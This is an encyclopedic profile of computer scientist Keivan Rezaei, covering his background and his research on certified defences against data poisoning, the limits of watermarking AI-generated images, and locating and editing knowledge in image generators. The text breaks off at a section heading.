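# Keivan Rezaei: Career and Research on Robustness, Interpretability and Machine Unlearning

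## Education, collaborators and present position

Keivan Rezaei is a computer scientist and doctoral student at the University of Maryland, College Park, who studies what large machine-learning models have learned, where that knowledge is stored, and how to change or remove it. Rezaei began the PhD in September 2022, advised by Soheil Feizi, who works on the reliability of AI systems, and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, an algorithms theorist who also works on game theory and auctions. Most of Rezaei's papers since then concern image and language models, and a smaller group concerns markets and incentives.

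*Knowledge Localization, Editing, and Unlearning in Foundation Models* (Rezaei, 2025), a doctoral thesis proposal, described three areas of work on foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In vision models, Rezaei looked for ways to translate internal signals into concepts that a person can name, and to explain why the models fail. In text-to-image generators, Rezaei aimed to find and modify the layers responsible for a particular concept. The third area was machine unlearning in language models, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. As a second-year student, Rezaei had also listed tampered training data and mechanism design among the main topics on a personal homepage, but the proposal's title and summary mention neither. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that deals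 with writing rules for self-interested participants.

### Models, weights and training data

All the work on AI starts from a trained model, and a very small one is enough to show what that is. Suppose a program has to guess the price of a flat from its floor area *x*, and does so by multiplying the area by a single number *w*. That number is the model's only weight. The training data are examples with known answers. Say there is one, a flat of 50 square metres that sold for 100 thousand dollars. Training begins from an arbitrary weight, perhaps *w* = 1, which gives a guess of 50, far too low. The program scores the guess with a loss function, here the squared error (*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the true price, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

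*w* ← *w* − *η* · 2*x*(*wx* − *y*)

With a step size *η* of 0.0001, the weight rises from 1 to 1.5 and the guess from 50 to 75. The next step takes them to 1.75 and 87.5. The error halves with each step, and the weight approaches 2.

If a second flat of the same size sold for 120, the weight with the lowest total loss becomes 2.2, a compromise between the two sales. The finished model contains neither sale. If somebody maliciously enters the second price as 1,200, the best weight jumps to 13 and the model overprices every flat in town. Tampering with training examples so that the trained model makes errors is called data poisoning. If the price is entered correctly but the second seller asks for the record to be removed, deleting it from the file leaves the weight at 2.2. The weight returns to 2 only when someone retrains the model without that sale.

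A model with one weight can be retrained in an instant, and the weight has an obvious meaning (price per square metre). A large language model has billions of weights, adjusted during training until the model predicts the next word of a text well, and inspecting one reveals almost nothing. Information from the training data spreads across all those internal connections, according to *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, a University of Maryland news story about Rezaei's unlearning research, and retraining from scratch can cost millions of dollars. These difficulties explain the interest in shortcuts.

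Engineers arrange the weights of a large model in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on, and the last layer's output is the answer, such as a label for a photograph, a next word or a picture. This arrangement lets researchers look for the parts of a model that control a given style, object or fact, which is called knowledge localization. Model editing means changing selected weights to alter the model's stored knowledge without retraining it. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, mainly to recover from crashes and hardware failures. Rezaei's later work on unlearning depends on having a checkpoint.

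### Competitions and first degree

Rezaei came to this research from competitive programming, in which contestants write programs to solve algorithmic problems within strict time limits. Rezaei's CV from early 2024 lists a gold medal at the 2017 Iranian National Olympiad in Informatics and a silver at the 2018 International Olympiad in Informatics in Tsukuba, Japan. The international contest had 335 contestants from 87 countries. According to the olympiad's figures, 29 of them won gold and 55 won silver, so Rezaei must have finished between 30th and 84th.

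Rezaei then took a degree in computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, from September 2018 to July 2022, and finished ranked first with an average of 19.85 out of 20. Rezaei also continued to compete in contests. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams, Rezaei's team came second in the Tehran regional in 2018, won it in 2019, and placed 33rd at the 2020 world finals in Moscow. After moving to Maryland, Rezaei was on a team that came third at the North American championship in 2023.

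Rezaei also taught algorithms at a high school from 2017 to 2019, headed an online course on data structures in 2019 and worked as a teaching assistant at Sharif in algorithm design and compiler design. From autumn 2019 to summer 2022, Rezaei served on the national olympiad committee, setting exams to select students and running camps to prepare them. Rezaei led Iran's team at the international olympiad in 2021, three years after competing there.

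Rezaei began research with two summer internships, neither of them on the large models studied in the later papers. In 2020 Rezaei worked under Andreas Karrenbauer of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, in Germany, on semidefinite programming, a family of optimisation problems in which the unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues rather than a list of numbers. The project applied a mathematical model of *Physarum*, a slime mould that feeds through a network of tubes, to these problems. In the basic form of that model, a tube thickens when the flow through it exceeds its capacity and shrinks when the flow falls short, so wasteful routes gradually disappear. The same rule can be run on a computer as a method for solving optimisation problems.

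The 2021 internship was closer to machine learning. Rezaei joined Nicolas Flammarion's Theory of Machine Learning laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, to study how fast the optimisation algorithms used in training converge. In the example of the flat, the convergence rate is how fast the error shrinks, which is by half at each step. The rate is much harder to establish for a model with many weights, and it matters in practice because each step takes computing time.

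Between these internships and the PhD, Rezaei held the only industry job listed on the CV, as a data scientist from winter to summer 2022 at Torob, an Iranian search engine that finds the lowest price for a product. Rezaei analysed and improved the search results and wrote baseline solutions for competitors to beat in a contest called the Torob Challenge.

### The two advisers

Rezaei entered Maryland with a Dean's Fellowship and spent the first autumn as a teaching assistant in algorithms while starting research with both advisers. Both had earned their undergraduate degrees at Sharif and their doctorates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

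Feizi completed a doctorate at MIT in 2016 and held a postdoctoral post at Stanford before joining Maryland, according to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi*. In *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, Feizi divides the group's research into six themes. Rezaei has at least one paper in each of four: robustness, meaning defences against changes to a model's data or inputs, some of which come with a mathematical proof; interpretability, which for Feizi includes locating and editing knowledge inside models; provenance, which concerns the limits of detecting AI-generated text and images; and unlearning. The other two themes are AI agents and the general capabilities of foundation models. This overlap suggests that Rezaei's choice of problems largely reflects the laboratory's shared programme, and most of the papers have several authors from the group.

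Hajiaghayi's interests lie further from AI. *Mohammad Hajiaghayi*, a profile from the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS), lists algorithmic game theory, auctions, network design and approximation algorithms among them. Algorithmic game theory studies which rules lead to a good result when participants pursue their own interests, and whether a computer could work out that result in reasonable time. Online advertising is a standard case, since advertisers bid for space and will misreport what it is worth to them if doing so benefits them. Hajiaghayi's website, *Welcome to MohammadTaghi HajiAghayi's homepage*, mentions work for Amazon's advertising division from January 2019 and a research post at Google since November 2023.

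Rezaei's first papers with Hajiaghayi were about delegation and did not involve neural networks. In a typical delegation problem, an employer relies on recruiters to find a candidate. The recruiters see people the employer never meets, but they have their own preferences and may propose the candidate who suits them best. The employer can announce in advance which proposals are acceptable, and the question is how much the employer still loses compared with searching in person. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023) studies the version with several recruiters. *A Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2024) studies an employer who faces the problem repeatedly. Regret is the gap between what a decision-maker earned over all the rounds and what a benchmark rule, typically the best one in hindsight, would have earned.

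*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023), on large language models (LLMs), is the only paper on the 2024 CV that both advisers co-wrote. Their groups had already collaborated on *Run-Off Election* (2023), a paper on poisoned data. Rezaei shared the leading role with Kiarash Banihashem, one of Hajiaghayi's students, and Feizi was the supervising author.

### Collaborators

Author order means different things on different papers of Rezaei's. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, the last is usually the supervisor, and asterisks mark equal contributions. Theorists tend to list authors alphabetically, and Rezaei marks both delegation papers as alphabetical, so an author's position in those lists doesn't show how much they contributed.

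Mehrdad Saberi has been associated with Rezaei longer than any other frequent co-author. Saberi's curriculum vitae shows an early career closely parallel to Rezaei's: a silver medal at the same international olympiad in 2018, the same degree at Sharif in the same years, a Max Planck internship in summer 2020 (on a different subject, network routing) and an internship with Flammarion at EPFL in summer 2021. Saberi joined Feizi's group in January 2023, a term after Rezaei. They contributed equally to *PRIME* (2024), a paper on describing the failures of image classifiers. Saberi was first author of *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2024), which Rezaei also worked on, and a co-author of *Revisiting the Past* (2026), an unlearning paper that Rezaei led.

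Mazda Moayeri, another of Feizi's students, co-authored *PRIME* and was an equal contributor to *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), which connects the internal signals of vision models to words. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan co-authored the paper on image detectors, a subject within the research that led to Sadasivan's thesis, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025).

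Rezaei worked on image generators with Samyadeep Basu, who defended the thesis *Interpreting Deep Learning Models and Unlocking New Capabilities With It* in March 2025. They co-authored *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) and *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025). Both papers are about which parts of a generator store information about a style or an object.

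Suho Shin belonged to Hajiaghayi's group and co-wrote all four papers on incentives: the two on delegation, the 2023 paper on advertising, and its successor, *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). Shin finished a PhD on algorithmic delegation in 2026 and, according to Hajiaghayi, then took a joint postdoctoral position at Stanford and MIT.

Abhilasha Ravichander, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (not the institute where Rezaei interned), is the only regular collaborator discussed here from outside Maryland. Ravichander worked with Rezaei on both main unlearning papers, *RESTOR* (2025) and *Revisiting the Past*.

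The bibliographic database entry *Keivan Rezaei* lists at least 20 papers by Rezaei between 2023 and 2025. It counts two of them twice, as a preprint and as a published version, which leaves 18 titles. That is still a large number for three years of doctoral study, and is partly due to the size of the teams.

### Present position

Rezaei presented a thesis proposal at the University of Maryland on 4 September 2025. In an American doctorate, the student proposes a thesis by showing a committee the work so far and the plan for the rest, and defends the finished thesis later. In spring 2026, the month after the International Conference on Learning Representations in Rio de Janeiro, the university described Rezaei as a fourth-year doctoral student in computer science and the lead author of *Revisiting the Past*.

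This is the latest dated position, and two undated lists agree with it. *The Lab & Beyond*, the roster of Feizi's Reliable AI Lab, lists Rezaei and Saberi as current PhD students and Basu, Sadasivan and Moayeri as 2025 graduates. Hajiaghayi's page, which is recent enough to include Shin's 2026 doctorate, also lists Rezaei as a current student, jointly advised with Feizi. Rezaei's own homepage still describes a second-year student and is about two years out of date.

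## Robustness, 2022–2024: poisoned training data and the limits of detecting AI images

Rezaei's first AI research at Maryland dealt with data poisoning. In the example of the flats, one false sale price spoiled every later estimate, and a large training set gives an attacker far more chances to insert false data. Nobody can rigorously check data gathered at the scale of the internet, as Ooi observes in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*. Feizi's group therefore worked on certified robustness, a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack up to a stated size. For poisoning, the size is the number of training examples the attacker adds or removes. Wang, Levine and Feizi aimed for a separate guarantee for each prediction, so the prediction for one photograph of a cat might be safe against 20 added or removed examples and the prediction for another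 against only two.

### Voting against poisoned data

The guarantees come from voting. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the most common answer. A tampered example can mislead only the model trained on the part that contains it, so the guarantee can be calculated from the vote counts. If the winning class leads the runner-up by 11 votes, no five tampered examples can change the answer, because each model that switches from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by 2.

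With 50 models, this method cannot protect even a unanimous answer if poisoning changes more than 25 of their votes, however large the training set is. Using more models raises that limit, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes even without poisoning. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* presents Finite Aggregation, a method that splits the data into smaller pieces and combines copies of them into larger, overlapping sets.

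*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if accurate prediction takes *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned ones proportional to *N*/*n*. For example, a task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, with 50,000 available, would tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones. The conjecture has been proved in several special cases. If it is true in general, voting already tolerates as many poisoned examples as any defense could, up to a constant factor, provided that its models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. Counting the votes better could still improve that constant.

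Rezaei's paper on the subject, *Run-Off Election* (2023), starts from the observation that a plain vote discards information. Each model scores every class, but the vote counts only its first choice. Suppose nine models choose between classes A, B and C, and four put A first, three put B first and two put C first. A leads B by one vote, so switching a single model from A to B reverses the result, and the prediction has no guarantee. The two models that chose C don't affect the contest between A and B, although their scores show which of the two they rank higher. A run-off drops C and uses those scores. If both models score A higher than B, A wins by 6 to 3, and it still wins by 5 to 4 if one of its models switches to B.

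That lead alone does not certify the answer, because an attacker can also interfere with the first round. The attacker can keep A out of the run-off by switching A models to C. Switching one makes the first round 3–3–3, and A goes through only if the tie-break favours it. Switching two leaves A in last place. The attacker can also change A's opponent. If one B model switches to C, the first round ends with 4 votes for A, 3 for C and 2 for B, so A faces C. If the two remaining B models prefer C, A loses by 5 to 4, and one tampered example has changed the answer despite A's comfortable lead over B.

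The certificate therefore has to cover both rounds. It is the smaller of two amounts of tampering: the most A can withstand without being eliminated in the first round, and the most it can withstand in the second against any opponent that could reach that round.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of tampered training examples. Adding the run-off to the two existing voting methods raised certified accuracy by up to 3 or 4 percentage points. Combining it with a boosted version of Deep Partition Aggregation beat the best previous results by around 12 to 27 points. These larger gains include the effect of the boosting,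 so they overstate the run-off's own contribution. In many cases, the run-off also outperformed the previous best method with a thirty-second of the computing power.

### A limit on hidden marks

Later in 2023 Rezaei joined a project on software that tells AI-generated images from real ones, a problem in which attackers have a mathematical advantage. Rezaei was the third of seven authors on the resulting paper, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan et al., 2023), which the team presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

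Most of the paper concerns watermarks, hidden signals that a developer places in generated images so that software can later recognise them. A detector makes an evasion error when it misses the watermark in a marked image, and a spoofing error when it flags an image that never had one. Spoofing could make a real, obscene photograph look like the output of a particular company's image generator.

The main theorem puts a floor under the two errors together, once someone has added random noise to the images and cleaned it off again:

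*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ 1 − erf( √*ᾱ* · *W* / (2√(2(1 − *ᾱ*))) )

Here *e*₀ is the evasion error and *e*₁ the spoofing error, each a share between 0 and 1. *W* is the Wasserstein distance between watermarked and unmarked images, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing the two groups. A subtle watermark makes *W* small because every marked image is almost identical to an unmarked one. The symbol *ᾱ* describes how much of the original picture remains under the noise, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). The Gauss error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0.

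If *ᾱ* is 0.5 and *W* is 1, the right-hand side is about 0.62, so a detector that misses 10% of watermarked images must wrongly flag at least 52% of unwatermarked ones. The right-hand side drops to 0.32 when *W* is 2. When *W* is 10, it is below one in a million, too small to restrict the detector in practice.

The proof begins with two nearly identical images. Adding random noise to each produces a range of possible noisy versions, and the closer the originals are, the more these ranges overlap. A noisy image from the overlap could have come from either original. Averaging over all the pairs gives a limit on how well anyone can tell the two groups apart, which depends only on *W* and the amount of noise. Cleaning up the noisy images can't restore the difference, because the cleaning software uses only the noisy image. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the floor on detection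 errors applies even to a detector that knows the secret key. Heavier noise raises this floor but also makes the cleaned image less like the original.

Both errors in the formula refer to images after this processing, so the theorem doesn't imply that a detector will start to flag unprocessed photographs. In the 2023 experiments, the processing mainly caused the detector to miss marks. Saberi and colleagues also reported practical attacks that removed or imitated the marks of the schemes they tested, with varying success, including schemes the theorem does not cover.

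For classifiers that look for signs of fakery without any watermark, the paper proves a separate trade-off, between accuracy and tolerance of noise. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the simplest case, where noise of strength *σ* never changes the detector's answers, the limit is

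AUROC ≤ ½ + *ψ* − *ψ*²/2, with *ψ* = erf( *W* / (2√2 *σ*) )

*W* is now the distance between real and fake images as the detector represents them internally. If *W* equals *σ*, AUROC cannot exceed 0.81. If a better generator halves the distance, the limit falls to 0.68. Tolerating less noise raises the limit, but small disturbances will then change the detector's answers. In tests on real and manipulated faces, the detectors that tolerated more noise also separated the two groups less well.

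Detectors that fall well short of the theorem's limit can still be improved. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) tested four classifier-based detectors against five attacks and found that a simple defence made them significantly more robust to the strongest attack.

### Exceptions and replies

The watermark theorem is of little use when marked and unmarked images are far apart. Saberi and colleagues measured the average distance between the two versions of an image, taking all pixels together. It was between 4 and 7 for four subtle schemes, 17 for StegaStamp, which makes more noticeable changes, and 118 for Tree-Ring.

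Tree-Ring works inside a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It places a pattern in the starting noise, from which the whole picture develops. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that such a signal can remain detectable even after another model re-creates the image. Tree-Ring's measured distance is so large because its images have no near-identical unmarked counterparts. That measurement is only an upper limit on *W*, so it can't prove that the theorem fails to apply. The experiments are better evidence, because Tree-Ring largely withstood the noise and cleaning that defeated the subtle marks.

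Saberi and colleagues concluded that a robust watermark was "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". It would have to change the image substantially, resist an ordinary classifier trained to spot it, and not carry over when someone blends a marked image into an unmarked one.

Watermark designers responded in several ways. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) lists watermarks in a diffusion model's internal representation, cryptographic codes in the starting noise, and VINE, a scheme built to withstand AI editing. *SEAL* (2025) ties the watermark to the meaning of the picture, so the detector rejects a watermark that a forger has copied onto a different picture.

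*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a watermark can survive any sufficiently small alteration. Its detector makes many noisy copies of an image, reads the mark from each and takes the median share of correct bits. If at least 84% of the copies score above the detection threshold, no alteration smaller than the standard deviation of the noise can remove the mark. The paper gives a matching guarantee against forgery. These alterations are faint, however, because in this example the total change across all pixels has to be smaller than the typical noise on a single pixel. The result doesn't conflict with the 2023 theorem, which covers processing that can change an image far more.

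*Spread them Apart* (2025) has a simpler guarantee. Its method stores bits in the brightness differences between secret pairs of pixels. If two pixels differ by 10 levels, changing each by less than 5 cannot reverse their order.

By October 2025, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image system had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The system adds the watermark after an image is generated and must keep it invisible, so it can't simply rely on large changes to the image. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and have tried to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. They opened the verification service only to trusted testers, and they list query limits among the possible safeguards.

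### Watermarks in 2025 and 2026

Later tests broadly fit the 2023 analysis. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 watermarks under 34 kinds of attack. Of these watermarks, 26 are added to finished images and six are built into the generation process. No watermark withstood every attack. Many recent ones survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but rotating the image by an odd angle defeated many otherwise strong ones. Watermarks added to finished images did worst when another model re-created the image, because new content replaced most of the signal. Two of the built-in watermarks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better.

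Built-in marks have drawbacks too. Only someone who controls the generator can add them. *OptMark* (2025) found that Tree-Ring's successors either remained vulnerable to geometric changes or couldn't carry enough information, and proposed a design to solve both problems. A mark that resists removal can also still be forged. In tests reported in *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026), Gaussian Shading resisted removal but failed against forgery, while Stable Signature, another built-in mark, resisted forgery but failed against removal. The paper's own design identified ownership correctly in 99% of cases under removal attacks and 96.3% under forgery attacks.

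Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, questioned the whole approach of hiding marks in the starting noise. To read such a mark, the detector has to run the generator backwards, from the picture to the noise, and a small change in the picture can grow along the way. They proved that a mark survives any alteration whose stretching factor, the most by which it can enlarge the difference between two images, is no greater than

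*R* / (*L* · *r*) − 1

*R* is the error that the detector tolerates, *r* is the error present even without an attack, and *L* is the stretching factor of the trip through the generator and back. If *R* is three times *r*, the result is 0.5 when *L* is 2 and 0 when *L* is 3, at which point the guarantee has almost disappeared. Allowing fewer false alarms weakens the guarantee further, because it requires a smaller *R*.

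Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend adding marks to finished images, whereas Abud and colleagues favour built-in marks wherever the generator allows them. The formula gives a condition under which a mark is certain to survive, but a mark that fails the condition may survive anyway, so the formula does not settle the dispute. The proof also assumes an idealised denoiser and a generator that runs backwards exactly, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice. For images that another model has re-created, the *WARP* measurements are more direct evidence, and they favour built-in marks.

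## Interpretability, 2023–2025: describing failures and locating knowledge in image models

Rezaei also worked on interpretability during the watermark project. The first two papers were on image classifiers. Later research was on image generators, and the aim was to find the few layers that control a style, an object or a fact, and to edit only those layers.

### Putting words to image classifiers

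An image classifier turns a photograph into a long list of numbers and chooses a label from that list. People can't read the numbers. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, produces similar lists for a picture and for words that describe it. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a linear map can translate another model's numbers into CLIP's. They chose a matrix *W* and an offset *b* to minimise the average of

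‖*W*ᵀ*f*(*x*) + *b* − *g*(*x*)‖²

over a large set of photographs *x*, where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's list and *g*(*x*) is CLIP's. They kept the map this simple so that it would not change the meaning of what it translates. After translation, a program can compare a photograph directly with a phrase such as "in a tree". Models trained on images without any labels could then sort photographs into 17 categories with 85% accuracy, simply by picking the category whose name was closest.

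The other paper, *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023), describes the kinds of image that a classifier gets wrong. Earlier methods grouped misclassified images by the similarity of their numerical representations and then looked for words to describe each group, but the descriptions sometimes fitted badly. *PRIME* instead starts by using a tagging model to label every image with terms such as "grass" or "snow", then tries combinations of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure mode if accuracy on those images is far below the average for the class, and if dropping any one of the tags gives an easier group. One classifier recognised 86.23% of apes overall, but only 41.88% when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" applied together. The method depends on the accuracy of its tagging model, and a tag such as "black" may refer to the background instead of the ape.

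### How a prompt reaches the picture

A description of a failure doesn't show which weights to change. Rezaei and Basu took up that problem in diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real image *x*₀ and mix in random noise *ε*:

*x* = √*ᾱ* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*) · *ε*

As in the watermark theorem, *ᾱ* describes how much of the original remains. A neural network estimates the noise from the noisy image and the caption, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a picture, the generator subtracts part of the estimated noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, uses a UNet, a network that shrinks the image to work on its overall layout and then enlarges it again.

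The prompt takes a separate route. A text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embeddings enter the UNet through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, every patch of the picture produces a query, and every word produces a key and a value. The layer then computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a query. The softmax function turns a patch's scaled scores with each word into shares that add up to 1. If a patch of sky has a score of 2 with "Gogh" and 0 with "house", the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so most of what the layer adds to that patch comes from "Gogh". Rezaei and Basu's method later edits two matrices of weights, one that produces the keys and one that produces the values.

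### Causal tracing on newer models

Basu had already looked for knowledge in Stable Diffusion with causal tracing, a method borrowed from research on language models. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran the generator three times for each test. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", so the style disappeared from the picture. In the third, they kept the noise but copied in one layer's output from the normal run. If the style came back, that layer carried the missing information.

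In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer passed the test, and only at the last word of the subject. Self-attention works like cross-attention, except that the words attend to one another. Editing that layer removed a style in under a second. In the UNet, the information was spread over many layers, and the cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant.

The method was much less useful on two newer generators, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single decisive place in the text encoder of either. They suggest that such a place appears only when a generator uses CLIP's text encoder by itself. SD-XL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd uses a different kind, called T5. In the UNet, about 5% of SD-XL's layers could restore the missing content, and none of DeepFloyd's had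 a strong effect. Scattered layers are also hard to edit because each can restore the content by itself, so an edit has to change all of them, and many contain steps that rule out a simple formula for the new weights.

### The LocoGen search

The 2024 paper, on which Basu and Rezaei are joint first authors, replaced tracing with LocoGen. Normally every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt. LocoGen gives most of them "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and gives a few adjacent layers "a painting", starting from the same random noise as the normal run. If the Van Gogh style disappears, those few layers control it.

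To find these layers, the program slides a window of *m* adjacent layers through the network and generates a set of pictures at each position. It rates the pictures by CLIP-Score, which measures how well a picture matches a text. For a style or an object, it picks the window whose pictures match the original prompt least. For a fact, it picks the window whose pictures best match a corrected prompt, for instance one with "Prince Charles" in place of "British monarch". It looks for the smallest *m* at which the chosen window's score passes a set threshold.

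SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers. There are 54,740 ways to choose three of them but only 68 ways to choose three in a row, so LocoGen keeps the search practical by testing only consecutive layers. This means it can't find a set of layers that are far apart. Three layers starting at layer 45 control both style and facts, although a chart caption in the paper gives five for facts. Objects depend on five layers starting at layer 15. Three layers are about 4% of the cross-attention layers, and five are about 7%.

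In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 control style, and two starting at layer 6 control objects and facts. The locations are the same in OpenJourney, which has a similar architecture but was trained further on images from another generator. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on the data used for that further training.

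Five people then compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the changed prompt, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper reports success in 92.58% of cases, but this counts every rating above 1. If success requires a rating of at least 3, the figure is about 96% for facts, 81% for objects and 64% for style, where only 14% of the ratings were 5. Changing the prompt for the chosen layers clearly affects an artist's style but often doesn't remove it completely.

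In four of the five generators, one window of layers worked for a whole type of content, whatever the prompt. In DeepFloyd, the layers varied by concept, so a developer would have to search again for each one. The British monarch was controlled from layer 6, the president of the United States and Van Gogh's style from layer 12, and Monet's style from layer 16.

### Rewriting the weights with LocoEdit

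LocoGen changes the prompt only while a picture is being made. LocoEdit makes the change permanent by rewriting the key and value matrices in the chosen layers, so that "Van Gogh" has the effect that "a painting" had before. For each matrix, it minimises

‖*XW* − *X′W*₀‖² + *λ*‖*W* − *W*₀‖²

*W*₀ is the old matrix and *W* the new one. The rows of *X* are embeddings taken from prompts that contain the style, one per prompt, and the rows of *X′* come from the same prompts without it. The first term is small when the new matrix treats the style as the old one treated its replacement. The second is small when the weights have changed little, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The best matrix can be calculated directly, without any training:

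*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ (*X*ᵀ*X′W*₀ + *λW*₀)

*I* is the identity matrix. To illustrate with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose the old weight is 3, the style's embedding is 2 and the replacement's is 1. The old outputs are then 6 for the style and 3 for the replacement. With *λ* at 0.01, the value used in the paper, the new weight is about 1.504 and the style's output drops to about 3.01. With *λ* at 4, the new weight would be 2.25 and the style's output 4.5, halfway to the target of 3.

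In a real model, the embeddings have many dimensions, and the formula changes the matrix only along the directions of the edited prompts' embeddings. A word whose embedding is at right angles to all of these directions produces exactly the same output as before the edit, but the outputs for words with related embeddings can still change.

The edits removed styles, altered trademarked characters such as Snoopy and updated outdated facts in four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. Style edits had a weaker effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL than in the other two. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit was about as good as earlier methods at removing styles, better at updating facts and slightly worse at changing objects. The edits had little effect on unrelated images. On 320 ordinary prompts, the average CLIP-Score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style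 edit and 29.40 after an object edit.

The team also tried a cruder intervention on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They identified which of the 1,280 outputs in the chosen layers differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name, and switched off the top 50 or 100. This also removed styles, but switching off more outputs reduced image quality.

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, even at the locations LocoGen had found, and the edited model produced meaningless images. The likely reason is DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder. In CLIP's encoder, each word's embedding can draw only on the words before it, so the last word of "Van Gogh" carries most of the information about the artist. T5 lets information flow in both directions, so information about the artist spreads to the other words, but LocoEdit changes how the model treats only one word.

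### Diffusion transformers

By 2025, many leading image generators had replaced the UNet with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks built around attention. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) adapted the search to this design. Rezaei was the third author.

Their method scores each block by how much the relevant words add to the picture there. For one word and one patch, the score is

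*c* = ‖ Σ *a*ₕ · *v*ₕ · *O*ₕ ‖

A block runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the sum covers all of them. For head *h*, *a*ₕ is the share of attention that the patch gives to the word, *v*ₕ is the word's value, and *O*ₕ is the matrix that turns the result into a change in the picture. The attention share alone would be misleading because, with a single head, a word with a share of 0.5 and a contribution of length 2 scores 1, while a word with a share of 0.2 and a contribution of length 10 scores 2. The program averages the scores over patches, prompts and random starting points, then picks the highest-scoring blocks. To check the choice, the team gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman".

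They tested three generators, PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). For the tests they built LOCK, a dataset of 62,400 prompts about artistic styles, celebrities, unsafe content, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals. It is heavily weighted towards art, with 1,108 styles but only 31 copyrighted characters and 20 landmarks.

How concentrated the knowledge was depended on both the model and the subject. It was in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, knowledge of animals was more spread out than knowledge of celebrities or copyrighted characters. Giving a neutral prompt to four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and removing Van Gogh's took around 12.

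The scoring method was about 28 times faster than trying every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α, but its six highest-scoring blocks lowered the CLIP score by 0.0194, compared with 0.0232 for the best consecutive run. The scoring method could choose any six blocks, including that run, so a high score is a good but imperfect guide to which blocks matter most.

Zarei and colleagues then retrained only the chosen blocks of PixArt-α. To teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs, they retrained nine blocks. The resulting pictures followed the prompt better than those from full retraining, and the model's knowledge of other dogs was damaged less. To remove each of 30 artists' styles, they retrained five blocks. The styles disappeared about as thoroughly as with full retraining, other content survived better, training was 15–20% faster, and memory use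 fell by about 30%. These gains are useful, though the speedup is modest for a method that leaves 23 of the 28 blocks unchanged.

### Does control show where knowledge is stored?

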